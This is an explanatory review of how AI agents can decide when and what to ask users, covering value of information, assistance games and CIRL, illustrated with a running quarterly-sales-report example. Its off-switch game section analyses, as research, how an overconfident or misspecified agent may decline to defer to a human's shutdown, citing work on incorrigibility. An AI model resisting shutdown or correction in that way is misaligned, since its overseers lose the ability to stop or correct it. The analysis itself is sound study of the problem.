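# Can an AI agent learn when and what to ask about its user's goals?

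## What goal elicitation is, and what it would mean to learn it

Goal elicitation means finding out what a user wants by interacting with them, whether through a question, a proposal or a pause partway through a job. It matters for AI agents, which are language models that can run code, search files and send messages, because people give them short instructions that leave things out. A task is underspecified when the missing information changes what would count as success. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from software bug reports in *Asking What Matters*, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

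Suppose a manager asks an agent in November for a report on last quarter's sales, and the company's fiscal year starts on 1 February. The report should cover July to September if the manager means calendar quarters, but August to October if they mean fiscal quarters. Two of the three months are the same, so the wrong report would look a lot like the right one, and the manager might present it at a board meeting without noticing the mistake. The agent can guess, look for clues in older reports, or ask.

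Some researchers would use rules outside the model to decide when and what it asks the user, and others think a model can learn to decide this itself.

### Three decisions

The agent has to decide whether to ask and, if so, when. If the last four reports in the company's files all used fiscal quarters, asking the manager whether to use them again only wastes the manager's time. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) call this skill "selective escalation", which means recognizing when neither exploration nor inference will supply missing information and asking someone who can.

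Deciding what to ask is separate from deciding when to ask. "Do you mean fiscal or calendar quarters?" settles the issue, while "Could you tell me more about the report?" may not. A question about chart colors would get a clear answer but hardly improve the report. (The next section covers how to measure that improvement, the value of information.) Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models working from a prompt alone tended to get one of these decisions wrong, either asking on every query or asking questions too vague to recover what was missing.

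A model can learn to choose good questions but still be poor at judging how many to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) withheld some of the details in long image descriptions and trained a small model to recover them by asking questions. During training the model had to ask exactly one question per hidden detail, so it could learn what to ask but not how many questions to ask. On new images it recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, against 27.7% before training. When it wasn't allowed to ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the gain came from the questions and not from better guessing. When the researchers let their trained models decide when to stop, the models asked fewer questions, and recovery dropped by 7 to 13 percentage points on average.

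The remaining decision is when to check in during the work. Some gaps only show up once the work has started. For example, the agent may open the sales database and find that one subsidiary closes its quarter on a different date. Trinh and colleagues planted several gaps in each of a set of database tasks and gave the tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its questions addressed 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

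Agents also check in for reasons other than clarifying vague requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops on its own. In 35% of cases it was offering the user a choice between approaches, in 13% clarifying a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% seeking approval before acting. Claude did the sorting, so the figures are rough.

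### The weights and what lies outside them

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, and they ordinarily stay fixed while it works. People write most of the rest of an agent by hand, including the standing instructions in its prompt, the permission settings, and the harness, which is the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. A protocol outside the weights is any of these other parts that sets when the model must or may ask the user a question. For example, if the company's programmers add a line of code that holds every report until the user confirms the date range, the agent will ask the manager to confirm it whatever the model computes.

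How often an agent asks depends on both the model and the harness it runs in. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents vague instructions for running live software systems. One model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it. Changing the model made a bigger difference. Within OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3%. Comparing how often models ask therefore means little unless they run in the same harness.

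### Policy, reward and the rest of the vocabulary

A policy maps what an agent has seen so far to what it does next. It is often written π(*a* | *h*), the probability of action *a* given the history *h*. In a language agent, the weights encode the policy. Given the manager's request and the files opened so far, the policy assigns some probability to querying the database, some to writing the report and some to asking.

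An episode is one run, from the request to the finished report. A reward is a number the training program assigns to what happened, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that high-reward behavior becomes more likely. A multi-turn reward scores a whole conversation or task. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right.

The standard mathematical description of the agent's situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward, and a rule for what the agent observes. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent can't observe part of the state.

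*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the task the user really wants, the user's current idea of it, and the conversation so far. The agent sees only the conversation. At each turn, it sends a message and either continues the conversation or commits to doing the task.

In the quarterly report example, the hidden part is whether the user means fiscal or calendar quarters. The agent might start with a belief of 70% calendar and 30% fiscal, and one truthful answer from the user would make it nearly certain. Asking is then an action that changes what the agent knows without changing the report, and the same reward covers both asking and working on the report.

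*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same kind of problem from an assistance game, a model in which the human and the assistant share a reward that only the human knows. Given an assumption about how the user behaves, the game becomes a POMDP. Solving it exactly is infeasible when goals and questions can be any English sentence, so practical systems approximate the solution.

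Learning by trial and error takes many conversations. M R and colleagues ran 256 per update for up to 300 updates, or as many as 76,800, which is too many to ask of volunteers. Researchers instead use a user simulator, a program that plays the user and is usually a language model told the hidden goal. M R and colleagues instructed theirs to answer only what it was asked. Trinh and colleagues built a stricter simulator, which returns a stored answer if the question matches one of the planted gaps and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

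Much of the recent training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The program runs the same task several times, scores each attempt, and compares each score with the group's average. With *g* attempts and rewards *r*₁ to *r*_g, attempt *j* gets the advantage

*A*_j = *r*_j − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_g) / *g*

The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that M R and colleagues leave out.

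Suppose the manager means fiscal quarters and the agent makes four attempts. In two of them it asks, gets the report right, and receives a reward of 1 each time. In the other two it guesses calendar quarters and receives 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 leaves +0.5 for each attempt that asked and −0.5 for each that guessed. The update then makes every word the agent wrote in the attempts that asked more likely, and every word it wrote in the others less likely.

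Now suppose the manager means calendar quarters. All four attempts score 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the episode. Under an outcome reward, only tasks where a guess would have been wrong train the model to ask.

### Five arrangements

The simplest way to get an agent to ask is a fixed protocol. For example, a developer can write "ask rules" in the settings file for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command that matches one of these rules goes to the user for confirmation, even in the mode that otherwise bypasses permission checks. The model doesn't decide whether to ask. Anthropic also gives the model a tool called AskUserQuestion, which it can call when it chooses. The tool is defined outside the model's weights, as the ask rules are, but the weights determine when the model calls it.

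A run-time rule is more flexible because it uses the model's own estimates. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model first writes a score for how unclear the request is, then picks an action. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the program withholds the action and asks for clarification.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' more elaborate system has a language model list several things the user might mean and estimate how likely each is. The system then simulates the user's answer to a candidate question and estimates how well the agent could act on that answer. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now. *CONTRA* (2026) generates many possible questions for a coding agent at run time and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. The stated reason is that models often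 miss necessary questions when left to decide for themselves. None of these systems trains the model to ask.

One can also train a separate module to ask the questions, without changing the agent's weights. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter module for a larger coding agent. The module reads the bug report and writes questions, and the answers go to the agent. The agent fixed as many bugs with the module's questions as with questions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and the module asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The module asks all its questions before the coding starts, so it cannot ask about problems that come up later.

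The other two arrangements train a single policy that both asks and acts. In one, the reward includes explicit terms for good asking. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, add up three scores, which measure success at the task, the effort that questions require from the user, and respect for the user's preferences about interaction. An episode gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each question the user cannot answer and 0.5 for each one that the user would have to do some work to answer.

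Learning to elicit goals can overlap with using run-time rules. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same measure of uncertainty to guide clarification at run time and as a reward in training.

Alternatively, the reward can depend only on the outcome, with no separate score for the questions. M R and colleagues come close to this. A single model asks the questions, decides whether to continue, and writes the final description, and the reward is the share of hidden details that the description contains. But they fixed the number of questions during training.

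Sun and colleagues ran a purer test by rewarding only task success and dropping their other two scores. On a task of locating the code that needs changing, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 56.8, about the same as the 56.3 it reached with the full reward. The share of sessions that required little effort from the user barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.5%, while the full reward raised it to 75.6%. This is roughly what one would expect, since the task-success reward did not take the user's effort into account.

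### Two senses of "end-to-end"

In the strict sense, learning to ask end-to-end means that one policy learns to ask and act together, from outcome reward alone, and is free to choose whether, what and when to ask. In the loose sense, it means that one policy both asks and acts, and learned to ask through reinforcement learning with any kind of reward. The literature often uses the loose sense. For example, *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as end-to-end, though the reward covers only the format of the output and another model's rating of each question, not whether the task succeeded.

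| Arrangement | What happens with the quarterly report | Strict sense | Loose sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | The program asks about dates before every report | No | No |
| Run-time rule | The program asks if the model's estimates make an answer look worth its cost | No | No |
| Question module | A second model asks, and the agent receives the answer | No | No |
| One policy, explicit rewards for asking | The agent asks because training scored such questions well | No | Yes |
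| One policy, outcome reward alone | The agent asks because asking led to more correct reports in training | Yes | Yes |

Some cases fall between the strict and loose senses. Dai and colleagues reward an agent for how highly it ranks the true task when it commits, and subtract a small penalty for every turn of conversation. Their reward is not based on scores for individual questions, but somebody chose the size of the penalty, so it fits the loose sense better.

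### The claim and the reply

The claim is that protocols outside the model's weights must govern whether it asks. Models trained to complete tasks fill gaps with guesses, and a model that has misread a request may not detect any need to ask. A rule in the surrounding program applies even then, so Ji and colleagues want the operating system to block destructive commands or require confirmation for them, regardless of why the model issued them.

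One view is that knowing when to ask, what to ask and when to check in are skills that agents can learn through reinforcement learning over whole conversations. On this view, today's agents guess because their training rewarded finished work and rarely punished confident wrong assumptions. Trinh and colleagues call the judgment these agents lack "undertrained rather than untrainable".

How much the two sides disagree depends on what "end-to-end" means. A model that learns to ask well from hand-built rewards supports the reply if the term is used loosely, but not if it is used strictly. In the strict sense, a defender of protocols can say that someone still wrote down what a good question is and just moved the rule from the running program into the reward. Developers can use both approaches. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and also keeps its permission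 system.

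## What a question is worth

Not every question is worth interrupting the user for, whether a rule or a trained model decides when to ask. Decision theory measures a question's benefit by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome if the agent hears the answer before acting instead of acting now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in "Information Value Theory" (1966).

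Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for language agents as follows. Let θ be something the user might want, *b*(θ) the probability the agent gives it, and *U*(θ, *a*) the reward if the user wants θ and the agent takes action *a*. The most the agent can expect from acting now is

*V*(*b*) = max_a Σ_θ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

A question *q* may bring any of several answers *y*. Each answer would change the agent's beliefs from *b* to *b*_y, and the agent would then pick the best action for its new beliefs. The value of the question is the average over the possible answers, minus what the agent could get now:

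VoI(*q*) = Σ_y *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) *V*(*b*_y) − *V*(*b*)

The agent should ask a question when the question's value is greater than the cost *c* of asking it. If several questions meet this condition, the agent should choose the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most.

In the quarterly report example, the agent is 70% sure that the manager means calendar quarters. If the right report earns a reward of 10 and the wrong one earns 0, writing the calendar report now has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and writing the fiscal one has 3. The agent can therefore expect at most 7 without asking. If it asks and the manager answers truthfully, it writes the right report and gets 10. The question is worth 10 − 7 = 3, and the agent should ask if the manager's time and the delay reduce the reward by less than that.

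Since the manager's answer removes all doubt, 3 is also the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = Σ_θ *b*(θ) max_a *U*(θ, *a*) − *V*(*b*)

No question can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information, so if that value is below 4, an agent with a penalty of 4 for any interruption can decide not to ask without considering specific questions. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health modelers, distinguishes this value from the value of learning a single unknown perfectly and the value of collecting a particular set of data. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that Rao and Daumé ranked clarifying questions by expected value of perfect information in 2018, and it treats asking partway through a task as another case of the same calculation.

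Most answers are imperfect. Suppose the manager is on a plane and the agent can only ask a colleague, who knows the manager's habits and is right 90% of the time. If the colleague says "calendar," the agent can be 95% sure the manager wants calendar quarters. If the colleague says "fiscal," it can be 79% sure of fiscal ones. Following the colleague's answer gives an expected reward of 9, so the question is worth 2. If the colleague is right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because even "fiscal" would leave the agent at 50/50, with no reason to switch from the calendar report.

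### Why a free answer never hurts on average

If asking carries no penalty, a question can't have a negative value, because the agent could always ignore the answer and write the calendar report anyway, which would earn the same 7 on average.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this argument using Jensen's inequality. For any fixed action, the expected reward is a straight-line function of the agent's beliefs. *V*(*b*) is the highest of these lines at each point, so it is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. The agent's beliefs after the answer must average out to its current beliefs. In the example, they move to 100% calendar with probability 0.7 and to 0% with probability 0.3, which averages to 70%. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so the average of *V*(*b*_y) is at least *V*(*b*). The two are equal when the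 same action is a best choice after every possible answer.

The result predates the literature on AI agents. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account, and I. J. Good answered with a proof in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

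The proof assumes that the question changes only what the agent knows, not the rewards. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without knowing. Similarly, an assistant buying its user a present could spoil the surprise by asking. Delay can also change the rewards, since a correct report is worth little if the manager's reply arrives after the board meeting. One can count the delay as part of *c*, but then *c* is no longer zero.

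The agent must also act well on what it hears. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that an agent whose choice of action doesn't depend on the answer gains nothing by asking. A language model can't search every possible report, either; it writes a few drafts and picks one. They prove a bound for this case. Suppose rewards span a range *D*, the model writes *K* drafts after hearing the answer, and each draft has at least a 1 − δ chance of falling within ε of the best possible one. The expected shortfall is then at most

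ε + (*D* − ε) δ^*K*

With *D* = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, that comes to 2.4 for one draft and 0.88 for two. The manager's answer is worth 3, which is more than either, so asking would still help a somewhat clumsy writer.

The assumption about probabilities is the most likely to fail in practice. The guarantee covers only what the agent expects given its own beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that a request means calendar quarters, but managers who write such requests mean fiscal quarters 30% of the time. The agent will value the question at 0.2 when it is really worth 3. Some agents may also have only a range of probabilities, such as 50% to 80%, instead of a single one. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to such beliefs under the plausible existing rules for making decisions with them.

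### When the user can correct the result later

So far the report has been final. Now suppose the manager will notice a wrong report and send it back, and that the whole correction, including the manager's annoyance and the second wait, costs *k*. Acting now brings 10 with probability 0.7 and 10 − *k* with probability 0.3, which averages 10 − 0.3*k*. Asking first brings 10 − *c*. Asking now therefore pays only if it costs less than 0.3*k*. If a correction costs 2, the question is worth 0.6, down from 3. (At *k* = 10 the correction uses up everything a right report is worth, and the value of the question is back at 3.)

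The value of asking depends heavily on whether the manager would notice the mistake, which is far from certain when the two reports look so alike. If the manager catches it only half the time, acting now is worth 8.5 − 0.15*k* on average. With *k* = 2, the question is worth 1.8, three times as much as when the manager catches every error. Easy correction is a good reason to skip questions about a chart or a draft email, where the user can see what went wrong, but a poor reason when errors look like correct work.

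Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this with ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who corrected any answer that missed the intended meaning. Using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, their system needed 5.6 questions per conversation at its most accurate setting when the first answer was final. When the user could send answers back, it needed 3.6 questions and corrections combined. Every other method they tested on that model used more clarifications when corrections were available. The simulated user caught errors far more reliably than a busy manager would, so the saving would probably be smaller with a real manager.

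### Information gain and confidence thresholds

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

*H* = −Σ_θ *b*(θ) log₂ *b*(θ)

Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the manager will present the report on Tuesday or Thursday, and gives each day 50%. The report will be ready in time and identical either way. Asking about the day removes 1 bit of entropy, while asking about the quarters, which have a 70/30 split, removes 0.88 bits, so an agent that maximizes information gain asks about the day first. That answer has a value of 0 because it wouldn't change the report.

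Information gain is the value of information when the agent is rewarded for being sure of what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show this by replacing the task reward with the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to what the user really wants. If there is no penalty for asking, the value of a question then equals the expected drop in entropy, which is the information gain. When they ran their system with this reward, ignoring the task mostly wasted the user's time. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, the information-gain version and another that asked until its entropy was low enough were about as accurate as the original, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

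The size of the mismatch depends on what the uncertainty is about. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, has several language models answer the original query again with that reply, and groups their answers by meaning. It then picks the question that most reduces the entropy of those groups. The Tuesday-or-Thursday question would score about zero under this method, since it wouldn't change the final answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures uncertainty about the user's goal instead, so its score depends on which details count as part of the goal. Neither kind of entropy reflects how serious a mistake would be.

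A simpler rule is to set a confidence threshold, so that the agent asks until it is, say, 90% sure. This is exactly right for some tasks. If a right report is worth *r*, a wrong one is worth 0, asking subtracts *c*, and the answer removes all doubt, then an agent with confidence *p* should ask when *r*(1 − *p*) > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*/*r*. With *c* = 1, the threshold is 90% if *r* = 10, 99% if *r* = 100, and 50% if *r* = 2. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore also assumes a value for *c*/*r*, perhaps without meaning to.

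Unequal mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose that presenting calendar figures to a board that expects fiscal ones has a reward of −20, while the opposite mistake still scores 0. The calendar report now has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and the fiscal report has 3. The agent's best guess is the fiscal report, even though it is 70% sure that the manager means calendar quarters. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, give the probability at which the best action switches:

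*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The agent loses *C* = 10 if it writes the fiscal report when the manager means calendar quarters, and gains *B* = 30 if it writes that report when the manager means fiscal quarters. It should switch to the fiscal report when the probability of fiscal quarters passes 25%, and it puts that probability at 30%. A perfect answer is now worth 10 − 3 = 7, up from 3, although neither the agent's confidence nor the entropy has changed.

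Dong and colleagues saw the same problem in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 for a correct guess, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. They tuned the rival rules separately for each penalty per question. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best rival rule was a 90% confidence threshold when the penalty was 0.01 or 0.02, a 50% threshold at 0.10, and asking no questions at 0.20. In one pair of games, the 90% threshold kept the model asking about an animal until question 17, though it had the right one at question 8, and let it stop after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis.

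### Questions that only work together

The formula for VoI(*q*) assumes that the agent will act right after getting the answer. This kind of calculation, which researchers call myopic, can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose the finance office knows whether last year's report used calendar or fiscal quarters, and the manager knows only whether this year's report should keep that basis or switch to the other one. The agent gives each possibility 50%. Either answer alone leaves the right basis at 50/50, so each question is worth 0 by itself, but the two together raise the expected reward from 5 to 10. If asking each question reduces the reward by 1, a myopic agent asks neither and expects 5, although asking both would give it an expected 8. Choosing questions by information gain wouldn't help, since either answer alone provides zero bits about the right basis. *Near-optimal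 Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the same exclusive-or structure to show that the information gained from a set of observations can exceed the sum of what each provides alone.

Weak evidence can add up in the same way. In the original example, asking one colleague who is right 70% of the time was worth nothing. If the agent asks two such colleagues, whose mistakes are independent, and both say "fiscal", it becomes 70% sure of fiscal quarters and changes the report. Asking both is therefore worth 0.84, because it raises the expected reward from 7 to 7.84.

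Heckerman and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for medical expert systems. If no single test is worth its cost, the program ranks the tests by net value and evaluates the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth its total cost, the program recommends the first test and repeats the calculation with the result. This method can still miss good combinations because it tries only one ordering. The myopic shortcut may do little harm in some fields, though. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which it didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

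A full calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, found efficient exact methods for variables linked in a chain, such as one sensor's readings over time. They also proved that just computing the value of a set of observations is #P-complete, or as hard as counting every solution to a large logic puzzle. This holds even for Naive Bayes models, where each observation depends on a single hidden cause. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note as a limitation that their system looks only one question ahead.

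### A standard for judging any asker

We can use the definition to score any agent, however it decides. Suppose half of an agent's tasks resemble the original example, and in the other half it is 98% sure what the manager means. A right report scores 10, a wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 1. Assume also that the agent's probabilities are accurate and that nobody corrects the report afterward.

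| Policy | 70% sure | 98% sure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 7 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| Always asks | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Asks when the answer is worth more than it costs | 9 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

An agent can reach 9.4 without doing this arithmetic if it asks in the first kind of task and not in the second. A trained network might do this, but we need experiments to find out whether training produces such a policy.

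Computing the value explicitly doesn't guarantee a good score either, because the probabilities it relies on may be inaccurate. Dong and colleagues had the language model state them, and its estimates were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. In the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method beat every tuned rival when the penalty per question was 0.05 or less, but at a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate probabilities, asking only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions.

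Someone also has to choose the rewards and penalties. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. In their question-answering tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize a message only if it exceeds a set number of words, and the penalty grows with the excess, so a short question has no penalty. Training on outcome reward alone penalizes no questions. Since an answer obtained without a penalty never lowers the expected reward, an agent trained that way has no reason to stop asking while any doubt remains.

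## Why uncertainty about the objective makes asking optimal

An agent benefits from asking what the user wants only if it is uncertain about the answer. If programmers fix the agent's objective as "produce the calendar-quarter report", no reply from the manager can change what the agent should do, so it has no reason to ask. In an assistance game, the agent's objective is instead to do what the manager wants, but it starts out uncertain what that is, with a probability for each possibility.

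Alan Fern and colleagues studied an early version of the assistance game, the hidden-goal problem, in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it can't observe. They modeled the person as part of the environment. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose to teach the assistant. Their model was later named the "assistance game". The assistant doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. For example, a robot should learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning, but it shouldn't want coffee itself.

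### The parts of the game

| Symbol | Meaning | In the quarterly report example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | States of the world | The files, the draft and the conversation so far |
| *A*_H, *A*_R | Actions open to the human and to the agent | The manager can reply or edit; the agent can search, write or ask |
| *T* | How actions change the state | A database query adds figures to the draft |
| Θ | Possible reward parameters | Calendar or fiscal quarters |
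| *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ) | The reward both players receive | 10 for the right report, 0 for the wrong one |
| *P*₀(*s*, θ) | The prior, which both players know | 70% calendar, 30% fiscal |
| γ | Discount factor, from 0 to 1 | How much a turn's delay reduces the reward |

The game begins with a draw of *s* and θ from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected value of Σ_t γ^t *R*(*s*_t, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ).

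Because the players share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the agent from learning, without extra reward for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would respond with 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less to the person, but the robot infers from it that the preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

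Fixing how the human behaves, as a policy π_H(*a*_H | *s*, θ), turns the game into a POMDP with θ hidden, because the human's replies become part of how the environment responds. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit this result to Rohin Shah and colleagues and call the new problem an assistance POMDP. Whenever the human does something, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

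*b*′(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) π_H(*a*_H | *s*, θ)

Under this definition, a question is an action like any other. Asking "Fiscal or calendar?" makes the manager's next action depend heavily on θ. Opening last year's report or showing the manager a draft could also change the agent's beliefs. Under the optimal policy, the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected future reward, so it asks when that action is a question. The value of information is this same comparison when the agent will ask at most one question.

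Exact solutions are still hard to compute. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduce the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses the fact that the human already knows everything relevant, and it drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance with learning the reward first. A reward learner gathers information, estimates the reward, and then acts on that estimate, whereas an assistant can mix learning and acting. In the paper's example, a robot makes a pie crust while its user is out and asks about the filling later. Similarly, August and September belong in the sales report under either reading, so the agent can compile those months while the manager is in a meeting and then ask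 whether to add July or October. An assistant can also skip questions that turn out not to matter.

### Letting the human say no

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to an agent that a human might want to stop. A robot has a plan but doesn't know its value to the human, *U*. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait, which is a simple kind of check-in. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

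If the human allows exactly the plans that are worth having, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0) }

The value of asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

Suppose the agent, still 70% sure that the manager wants the calendar report, plans to send it straight to the board, where the wrong report scores −20. Sending it now is worth 1 on average. Showing it to the manager first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the manager will stop the wrong report. Showing it first therefore gains 6, which matches the formula, since 6 is the smaller of 7 and 6. A clarifying question would do even better, because the answer "fiscal" lets the agent write the right report and get 10, whereas a veto leaves it with nothing to send.

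Waiting for the human's decision helps only if that decision depends on *U*. If the manager approved reports by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half as much as sending the report, and the agent would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

Real people fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and who lets a plan worth *U* proceed with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the manager approves the right report 88% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time. Showing the report is then worth 6.1, still far more than sending it, which is worth 1. But if the agent is 98% sure that the manager means calendar quarters, it expects 9.4 from sending the report and only 8.6 from showing it, so it sends the report without checking.

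Sometimes an agent is right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler turn it off. The danger is an overconfident agent. If the agent is completely certain of *U*, waiting is optimal only when the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first signals a preference. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

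Designers can't fix this by making agents as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and accomplish less, and the loss grew with the number of plans it had to choose from.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

**The human knows what they want, and it stays the same.** Suppose the manager has never thought about which quarters the board uses and replies with a guess that is right 60% of the time. That answer is worth nothing to an agent that is already 70% sure. An agent that assumes the manager knows will value the question at 3, ask it too early, and treat the guess as settled. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options while that person is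 still learning which they like. They warn that methods that infer preferences by assuming near-optimal choices can fail here. But if the person suggests the best option more often than any other, a robot that always picks the most common suggestion loses only a finite amount in total, however long the game lasts. This result depends on repeated suggestions, which the agent doesn't get from a manager who wants one report.

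**The prior includes the truth and gives it fair weight.** Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a goal that starts with zero probability stays there whatever the user says. If the manager wants a retail quarter of exactly 13 weeks and the agent has considered only calendar and fiscal quarters, it will offer two wrong choices. Asking "Which dates should it cover?" could reveal the problem, but only if the agent can add new possibilities to its list. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives cases in which a programmer's mistake in the set of possible rewards removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

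A prior can also include the truth but give it too little weight. The earlier agent, for example, was 98% sure that managers meant calendar quarters, when they meant fiscal quarters 30% of the time. This error leads the agent to skip the check that would have caught it. The agent sends the report and gets 1 on average, when showing it to the same error-prone manager first would have brought 6.1.

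**The model of the human is right.** Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much depends on this. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone building the second shape could start with either block, so a block at the side is only twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. If the robot gave that shape a probability *b* beforehand, it now gives it

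2*b* / (1 + *b*)

For *b* below 1/3, this is still less than 1/2. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever the person does, even though the person can see the mistake coming.

A robot that expects the person to choose informative moves does much better. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so it can infer the goal from a block at the side, whatever its prior. But this robot relies on the person to choose informative moves. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge a worry in earlier work that such robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether people are trying to teach. They reply that these robots still respond more to what people do, which gives people more control. An explicit question would avoid much of the guesswork, though the agent would still have to interpret a reply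 like "the usual one". One commenter in the forum discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* likes the approach but objects that nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what an AI can observe.

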